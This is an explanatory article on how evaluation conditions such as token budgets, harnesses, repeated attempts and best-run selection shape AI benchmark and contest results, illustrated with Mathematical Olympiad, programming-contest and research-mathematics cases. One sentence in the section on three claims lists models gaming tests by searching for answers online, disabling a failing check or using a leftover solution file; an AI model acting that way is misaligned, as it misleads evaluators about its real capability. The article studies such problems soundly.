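# How test and contest conditions affect what AI results show about real-world capability

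## What does an AI test score measure?

AI evaluation means setting tasks for an AI system and scoring the results. Most of the systems tested are language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that write text one small piece at a time. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and researchers, governments and buyers use them to judge what the model can do. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. It depends on the model, but also on how long the model could run, how many attempts it got, what help it had, and which tasks the testers picked.

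### How a test works

In the simplest kind of test, a program sends the model a question, the model writes a reply, and another program marks the reply. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, works this way. The model writes out its working and a final number, and the marking program checks whether that number exactly matches the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

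Testers must choose a rule for finding the final number in a model's written working, and that choice can change the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three such rules to the same saved GSM8K replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Harder tests use agents, which are models working in a loop. The model calls a tool, for instance to run code or open a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which is everything the model wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of things when it stopped. A flight-booking agent can write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful testers run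 each task several times.

Models read and write in units called tokens. OpenAI puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning uses tokens even when the user can't see it. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt before the testers' software stops it. If the budget is too small, the software cuts the model off mid-sentence and the attempt counts as a failure. This is why, in another of Verma's experiments, the same Qwen model scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

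The harness is the software around the model. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so the harness assembles what the model reads at each step, runs the tools it calls, shortens the history when it gets too long, retries after errors and submits the answer. Harnesses can do these jobs quite differently. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Not every such gap is necessarily due to the harness, because results also vary when the same harness is run again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, on one set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the result of about 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same one.

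### A notation for scores

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, put all of these conditions into one expression. Their October 2026 study gave five low-cost models extra computing while they worked on 350 tasks, and measured how much it helped. The quantity they estimate is

$$A(\mathcal{M}, \pi; D, I, E, H, B)$$

$A$ is the expected success rate, which is the average share of tasks the model would solve over many repeats of the test. The letters in the brackets stand for everything this rate depends on.

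| Symbol | What it stands for | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{M}$ | the model | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| $\pi$ | the procedure for using the model | answer once; write several answers and pick one; write, criticize and revise |
| $D$ | the task distribution: what kinds of task, in what mix | 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in apps, 30 command-line tasks |
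| $I$ | the information the model can see | public examples for programming problems |
| $E$ | the environment in which the work runs | the software libraries on the test machine |
| $H$ | the harness | the software that carries out tool calls and submits answers |
| $B$ | the budget | 131,072 tokens for one answer in mathematics |

Yang and colleagues call $\pi$ the protocol, but most evaluators use that word more broadly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, defines the protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation, from the choice of questions to the scoring of outputs. In this broader sense, the protocol includes everything in the brackets except the model. It also includes the scoring rule, which has no symbol of its own but is implied by the word "success".

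The study also has a rule for what counts against the budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tau(c_t) \le m_{\pi} B_d$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_T$ are all the calls to the model on one task, and $\tau$ counts the reasoning and answer tokens that each call produces. $B_d$ is the number of tokens allowed for a single answer in a given field, and $m_\pi$ is the multiple of $B_d$ that a procedure may use. A procedure with a multiple of four may use up to 524,288 tokens on one mathematics problem. The total includes calls in which the model compares or criticizes its own answers. Leaving these out would understate the tokens used by a procedure that drafts three answers and has the model choose among them.

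A score depends partly on the test environment, which is easy to overlook. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model used for comparison, at first scored 93 out of 100 on the programming problems, on a machine that lacked numpy, a common Python library for numerical work. Once the researchers supplied numpy, the score rose to 99 with no new work from the model. This illustrates Yang and colleagues' point that the measured rate belongs to the stated configuration and is not an intrinsic property of the model.

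Suppose a model attempts ten problems. It solves four with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem and six with a limit of 100,000. The testers then keep the larger limit but give the model five attempts at each problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right, and it solves seven. Only $B$ changed between the 40% and 60% scores, and only $\pi$ changed between 60% and 70%. The 70% score is an example of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, with $k = 5$.

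All three scores are accurate, but which one matters depends on how the answers will be used. The 70% is useful to someone with a reliable way to check answers, because they can pick out the correct one from the five attempts. For someone who will act on a single answer, the 40% is more relevant. A headline that the model "scores 70%" is accurate, but neither person can tell from it which kind of score it reports.

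### Comparing the score with people

A percentage alone is also hard to interpret, since 70% might be poor on one set of tasks and extraordinary on another. A human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks under stated conditions, provides a comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, but published baselines often leave out even basic conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and of the 49 with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that most claims of "super-human" performance rely on baselines too weak to support them.

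Time horizons use human working time to measure how hard a task is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time needed by a skilled person new to the project, who would take longer than a colleague who already knows it. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, and the model is usually much faster.

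### Three claims that rest on one score

People use the same score to support three claims of very different strength:

- The model can do these tasks under these conditions.
- The model could do these tasks under other conditions.
- The model can do a real job.

The test itself is the evidence for the claim about these tasks under these conditions, provided that it ran properly. Testers need repeated runs and an estimate of the uncertainty, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because models sometimes score points without doing the task. NAAIMES lists examples such as searching for the answers online, disabling a check that fails, and finding a solution file left on the test machine.

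A benchmark score can describe accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions or accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes the two. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain because the benchmark is only a sample of it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly on the questions in the set but not on the wider population.

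A test score may not indicate wider ability at all if the test problems or their answers were in the model's training data, because the model may have answered from memory. This problem is called contamination. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts a strong score as a sign of wider ability only if the model was not trained on the test material. Testers reduce the risk of contamination by keeping their questions or answers private.

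Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on the day, from competence, what they are able to do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) applies this distinction to AI testing. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the failure may come from a small budget or a confusing instruction. A high score is solid evidence that the model has the ability under the test's conditions, but a buyer can't tell from it how the model would do with a tenth of the budget. Claims about other conditions need more tests, in which the testers change one condition and hold the rest fixed.

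Capability elicitation is the search for conditions that bring out a model's ability. Evaluators adjust the prompts and settings, look at the results and adjust again, so they risk fitting their adjustments to the particular questions. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report the score on another, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

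Comparisons between models may also change with test conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across harnesses. The reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577), but I think even the top of that range is too low to justify choosing a model for one harness by its rank in another.

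The claim about a real job is the hardest to support, and it depends on both construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. External validity is how well results under test conditions hold in the real world.

A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the classic evidence that a test measures a construct: different tests of the same ability should agree with each other and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities. Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test can fail to measure its construct. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from those questions would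 not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

External validity needs evidence from the conditions of use, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. A benchmark can measure a real ability quite well and still be a poor guide to a job that uses that ability. METR, which measures AI time horizons, says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score.

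In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes the many steps between a benchmark score and a model's effects at work. The benchmark records a model's answers. A company then builds a product around the model, with search and other tools. Staff review the product's output, and the reviewed work affects clients. Each step needs its own evidence, and even sound evidence for every step may not support an inference from the score to the effect on clients. For example, one study might test a model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while another might test memos that a search-assisted product drafted and lawyers checked. Both concern "legal work", but the result of one need not support the other because the system, the task and the measure of success all differ.

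Reynolds's real case also comes from law. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources), based on how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation published in 2025 then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. A law firm can test whether such a tool works by having its own lawyers review the output on a sample of its own cases, and it may not need the benchmark score to decide.

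## Under what conditions did AI systems reach gold-medal scores and then full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI companies like to test their systems on it. It is useful for studying test conditions because the rules for students are fixed and public, and the companies have departed from them in different ways. The best AI score rose from 28 points out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. Some conditions became stricter over those years, which makes the rise more impressive. Nobody outside the companies has checked some of the other conditions, most importantly how much computing the systems used.

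### How students take the exam

Each country sends a team of six, who work alone. On each of two days they get four and a half hours for three problems, with only pen and paper, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in a post shortly after the 2025 contest. They may not communicate with each other or with their team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. They can ask the invigilators to clarify the wording of a problem.

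Each problem is worth seven points. Contestants have to write out a proof, so they lose points for a gap in the logic even if the final result is right. An exact-match program like the one that marks GSM8K can't grade proofs, so human experts do it.

The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year because it depends on how the students do. It was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind's account of its 2025 entry, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). In 2025, when gold required the equivalent of five perfect answers, roughly 10% of the 641 students won it, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

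### From silver in 2024 to gold in 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the Olympiad problems. Human experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

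Besides making the problems readable, the translation let a computer check each step of a proof, so a system could try a huge number of proofs and confirm with certainty when one worked. A student with a promising but wrong idea has no such automatic check.

In 2025, Google DeepMind stopped translating the problems. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a language model that reasons at length, read the official problem text and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. It solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points. Willison notes that it had no tools or internet access.

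The model did have other help. Luong and Lockhart describe "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them before it answers. The company also trained this version on extra material about multi-step proofs, gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Students also prepare with old solutions and hints, but they can't bring them into the exam. Luong and Lockhart don't specify whether the model could consult the collection during the exam, which would have made it an open-book test.

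OpenAI also reported 35 points in 2025, with an experimental language model. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, wrote that the company had tested the model "under the same rules as human contestants". Wei meant that the model had two sessions of 4.5 hours, used no tools or internet, worked from the official problem statements, and wrote its proofs in natural language.

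ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, stayed with formal proofs. Its system Seed-Prover officially scored 30 points, then reached 35 on the same problems after the company extended the computing. This small example shows that more computation can turn a silver-medal score into a gold-medal one.

### What the IMO could confirm

The organizers first coordinated officially with AI developers at the 2025 contest, according to The Express Tribune. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

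This confirmation covered only the proofs. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". In a statement on the 2025 AI results, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing the companies had used and whether people had been involved, or tell whether the results were reproducible. Dolinar added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it.

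OpenAI's result had even less outside checking. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that the company never formally entered. It worked on the published problems separately, so the IMO had no part in the grading. Three former IMO medalists graded the proofs, according to *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), a forum thread for users of Lean. OpenAI also put the proofs online, where any mathematician could check them.

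The companies have a reasonably strong case that they followed the contestants' rules on everything those rules mention. The two language models got the same text and the same hours as the students, and had no calculator or search engine. But the IMO wrote its rules for people, so it never needed to limit how fast a contestant works or how many copies of one may work at once.

### The same students under easier rules

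Tao uses this gap to argue that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on what resources and assistance the system gets and how people report its results. People tend instead to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach of current systems or out of reach.

To make the point, Tao imagines a team leader who changes the rules for the six students:

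- The students get several days for each problem. Alternatively, the official time stays the same, but the leader puts them in an expensive machine that speeds up time, so that months or years pass for them.
- The leader rewrites the problems beforehand in a form that the students find easier.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof-checking programs, textbooks or the internet.
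- All six work on the same problem together and share partial progress and dead ends.
- The leader points them toward good approaches and steps in when they spend too long on a bad one.
- Each student writes a solution, and the leader submits only the best.
- If no solution is good enough, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and nobody learns that it took part.

The students still write every solution under all of these rules, but a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the easier ones. Tao therefore advises caution in comparing AI systems with each other or with students without a controlled test whose conditions the competing teams did not choose.

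Several of the changes closely match what the companies did. In 2024, experts rewrote the problems for AlphaProof, which also had days to work on them. Parallel thinking resembles a team sharing its progress, and Gemini's instructions included advice, though it was only general. OpenAI had not entered the 2025 contest, so it could have kept quiet about a bad result.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes software that uses carefully designed prompts to have a model write a proof, check it and improve it. The baseline for comparison was generous, because the model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 2025 problems and the best one counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% on this baseline, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. With the checking and refining added, each model solved five of the six problems. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so it is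 harder for that model than for the other two to rule out that the training data included the problems.

Tao's argument is about the comparison with students. It doesn't show that the 2025 results were wrong, and Tao doesn't claim that they were. To judge whether a gold-medal score means that a system is as good as a gifted eighteen-year-old working under the same conditions, a reader needs to know how many drafts the system discarded.

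### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported the first perfect AI scores under the IMO's own grading. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited any human intervention during testing. Seven of the 666 students who took part got full marks.

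The two systems were quite different. Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, used the language model dots-note-3.0. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that it was the lightest of the three models in its family and still in beta. The company promised to release it openly, which would let outsiders repeat the test.

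Huawei entered an agent it had optimized for the contest. According to *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI takes IMO 2026 gold with full marks* (Zhong, 2026; in Chinese), the agent turned each problem into a formal representation by itself, reasoned through many steps, and reviewed its intermediate results. It could also call outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures while it reasoned.

| Entry | Score | Time | Form of the problems | Reported help or restrictions |
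|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 28 | minutes to three days per problem | experts translated them into formal language | computer-checked steps |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | within the 4.5-hour limit | official text | parallel thinking, collected solutions, general hints; no tools |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | two 4.5-hour sessions | official text | no tools or internet |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 30, then 35 | longer computing for the 35 | formal language | computer-checked steps |
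| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | within a set limit | the agent made its own formal version | algebra and drawing tools |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 | within a set limit | the students' problems, after their exam | no human intervention |

Part of Tao's objection does not apply to these results. Human experts no longer rewrite the problems. The organizers set a deadline and did the grading, so the companies did not choose all of the conditions. If people really stayed out of the process, nobody steered the system away from bad ideas.

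Huawei's system still had a clear difference in tools, since it used algebra software, which is on Tao's list and which no student may use. The time limit does less to make the conditions comparable than it seems to, because a company with enough chips can run a thousand attempts in parallel in the time a student needs for one, which is roughly Tao's time machine. Neither company reported how much computing it used when it announced its score, and a grader who sees one finished proof can't tell how many others the system wrote and rejected.

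AI companies can also still withdraw quietly if their systems do poorly. The IMO's scoreboard lists students' scores, good and bad, but the companies announced their own AI scores, and a company with a poor score had little reason to publish it.

### Running public models on the same problems

Several outsiders tested publicly available models within weeks of the 2026 contest. Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. All four scored a perfect 42, Das reported in a post that The Standard cites. With this many perfect scores, the results of Huawei and Xiaohongshu are very unlikely to be lucky successes among many failed entries.

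A perfect score from an outside run may not fit the students' time limit, though. Students have 270 minutes for three problems. If a model solved all six problems but spent 300 minutes on one of them, it would not finish that problem in time under the students' rules. It could then score at most 35 plus some partial credit, which could still be enough for gold in 2026 but not for full marks.

In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, tested how cheaply a model could reach gold by running eight models on the six problems in its own harness. Each model got the problem statement, an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and a single tool for submitting it. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

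| Model | Best score | Cost of best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

The median student, who is already one of the best young mathematicians in their country, scored 16. According to this table, six of the eight models reached the gold cutoff of 29, and even the weakest matched the median student.

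But Cline gave every model several attempts and kept the best score on each problem. Suppose a model tries two problems twice, scoring 7 and 2 points on the first try and 2 and 7 on the second. Each try totals 9 points, but the best scores on each problem add up to 14. The team leader in Tao's story also submits only the best solution, but has to guess which one that is. Cline chose after the grading, which gave the models a further advantage.

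Selecting the best run may matter little for GPT-5.6 Sol, since other groups also got perfect scores from it under other settings. It matters a lot for the headline about DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cleared the gold cutoff by one point. A single attempt might well miss the cutoff, and so might the same proofs if graded more strictly. The 12-cent cost also covers only the best run.

Das and Cline both tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same six problems in the same month. Das reported full marks, 42 points, and Cline reported 35. Differences in settings, attempts and grading could each explain part of the gap.

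### How much the problems themselves could show

A score also depends on which problems the organizers chose, and there are only six. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 exam was almost useless for measuring progress. It bases this on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated the difficulty of the first five problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Since 2000, only one other paper had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems both solved the first five problems but did not solve the sixth.

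Epoch AI then compared these ratings with what AI could already do. Two months before the contest, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The already public Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 2025 IMO problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries, each of which involved choosing among 32 drafts. The five successes therefore showed nothing new. The failure on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress, because no system had solved anything close to that hard. The results also couldn't be compared with AlphaProof's best from 2024, a problem rated 40, because the 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50.

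In the third problem, a condition holds for all positive whole numbers, so the natural first step is to try particular values, then prime numbers. The models did this, and it leads almost directly to the solution. The first problem, which was the easiest for people, asks about lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which reduces the problem to a tiny case. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that they lacked the spatial intuition and made up for it by thinking longer.

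Epoch AI does credit the systems with reliability. With only one submission per problem, they produced five long proofs without a logical gap, in a field where no program could check the proofs. That seems a bigger achievement than the article's title suggests. A model that gets five out of five right in a single sitting is much more useful to anyone who wants to use its proofs than one that can sometimes solve a problem of medium difficulty.

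The ratings are one expert's judgment, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the argument would hold even if they were fairly inaccurate. The argument applies much less to 2026. The gold cutoff fell from 35 to 29, which suggests the exam was harder for students. Cline lists median student scores of 7, 1, 0, 7, 2 and 0 on the six problems, so at least half of the students scored nothing on the third and sixth. The AI systems with perfect scores solved both, so an easy exam with one impossible problem at the end can't explain their results.

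A perfect score sets only a lower bound on a system's ability, so the contest can't rank systems that all score 42 points. Ranking them requires harder problems, and whether their skill extends to research mathematics is a separate question.

### Programming contests with shared hardware and repeated submissions

Programming contests let organizers control some conditions that the IMO leaves open. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan, invite the 12 best competitive programmers of the past year. In the heuristic division, they compete to find the best solution to one optimization problem, such as planning routes, that nobody can solve perfectly in the time available.

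An OpenAI model competed in AtCoder's 2025 World Tour Finals, and a human won. *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025) reports that all competitors, including OpenAI, had to use identical hardware provided by AtCoder. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* gave competitors ten hours and let them resubmit without a penalty, as long as they waited at least five minutes between submissions.

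The wait limits everyone to about 120 submissions in ten hours, which matters because a program can write new versions much faster than a person. Shared hardware also stops a competitor from testing thousands of versions privately on a bigger machine. However, large language models normally run in their developer's data center, so running the contest programs on equal hardware doesn't equalize the computing used to devise them.

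OpenAI's system won both divisions in 2026. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* kept the five-minute wait and closed submissions overnight between the two days. Psyho, a leading competitive programmer, guessed afterwards that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. In the algorithm division, where programs are either right or wrong, the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 humans solved.

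AtCoder had announced the match in advance and offered a prize to any finalist who beat the AI and came first. OpenAI therefore could not withdraw quietly, so the contest addressed the last item on Tao's list better than the IMO did. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* notes that OpenAI also sponsored the event, so it was not a neutral party.

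The algorithm division also gives feedback, which the IMO does not. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* states that judges assess solutions during the contest and that mistakes carry a five-minute penalty. A competitor who submits a wrong program finds out and can try again, whereas a wrong proof at the IMO loses the points.

The 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, shows how much such feedback can help. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The models got 11 right on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). If the contest had allowed one submission per problem, as the IMO did for the AI systems, OpenAI's models would also have solved 11. The human teams could resubmit too, so the comparison was fair by the contest's rules, but it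 measured something different from what the IMO measures.

AtCoder is stricter with people who use AI in its regular heuristic contests. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) prohibits entrants in the longer contests from using scripts that generate many AI outputs and select among them by score. In July 2026 the organizers were also considering a separate humans-only division.

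The closest match to human conditions so far may be a test at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO for school students. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model built for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best student. The system worked on the problems during the contest itself, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students.

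That list of shared limits should also include computing power, as the same work shows. On the 2025 IOI problems, a smaller Nemotron model scored 291 points after special training. When it could generate many solutions, evaluate them and refine them, the same model scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

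## Did success on olympiad problems carry over to research mathematics?

Soon after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal scores in July 2025, several mathematicians warned that the scores showed little about research ability. Within sixteen months, AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The sceptics were badly wrong about the timing, but they had good reasons not to infer research ability from an exam result, and some of those reasons still hold.

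### The sceptical argument in 2025

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled arriving at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University quoted him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, and added that the exam takes nine hours, while a research problem can take nine years. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, in a post that Willison reproduced, compared the average of an hour and a half per problem at the Olympiad with the months or years a problem takes in research.

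Extra time alone would not close this gap. Olympiad contestants know that each problem has a fairly short solution using school mathematics, because the organizers have already seen one. A researcher may not know whether a conjecture is true, whether any existing method can settle it, or whether a proof would take five pages or five hundred. In a long proof, one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Riehl found that chatbots were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong on current research, and that every model made the same mistake about a technical point in Riehl's field. Litt listed other likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data.

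The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that many top human scorers became competent but not stellar mathematicians, and that many first-rate mathematicians never excelled in contests. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had forecast that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", but he allowed that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome.

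The comparison with medalists is imperfect, though, because a new student with a gold medal has read very little research, whereas a language model has trained on a great deal of it. Part of what Buzzard lacked at Cambridge was knowledge that the models already had. But in 2025 there was little evidence that the models could use that knowledge to prove anything new.

### Ten unpublished problems

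The First Proof challenge tested this in early 2026 with ten problems that experts had solved in their own research but not published, so no model could have seen the answers. According to The Sociable, public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two correct.

OpenAI tried an unreleased model on the same problems and said the model may have solved five (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). According to The Stack, the rules prohibited human help, but researchers prompted the model along the way and did not keep clear transcripts. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result was the model's own work.

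These results fit the sceptics' view fairly well. More than six months after the gold medals, public models failed on most of a small set of research problems, and their flawed arguments looked right to a non-expert, as Riehl had described.

### The open problems that AI settled in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 that, among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than $n$. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion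 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

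The Riemann proof was produced under very different conditions from those of an exam, with an expert, Alpöge, working alongside Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge started in an easier setting and steered the work toward one that might allow two ideas to combine. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) reports that Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

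Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing the work used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). At least one attempt failed. A request for Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic described in August, produced a new related result but no proof. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

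On December 4, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. The papers give counterexamples.

People contributed to this result mainly through earlier mathematics. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that one of the two proofs follows a research program Morrison helped develop and uses lasagna modules, which Morrison defined with two colleagues. The other proof takes a different approach and has a computer-checked version in Lean. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the checked theorem covers one counterexample, while the papers state that there are infinitely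 many.

### A list of solved problems is not a success rate

These results show that AI can help solve famous open problems. But they have a denominator problem, because a mathematician can't use them to estimate how likely a model is to solve the next one without knowing how many problems the company tried. A developer could report ten solutions from a model that solves one problem in two or from a model that solves one in fifty.

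In summer 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It put the cost at under $2,000 each. As Willison (2026) pointed out, the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that there had been around 500 attempts. If that is right, and each failure cost up to $2,000, the cost per solution was up to $100,000 with failures included.

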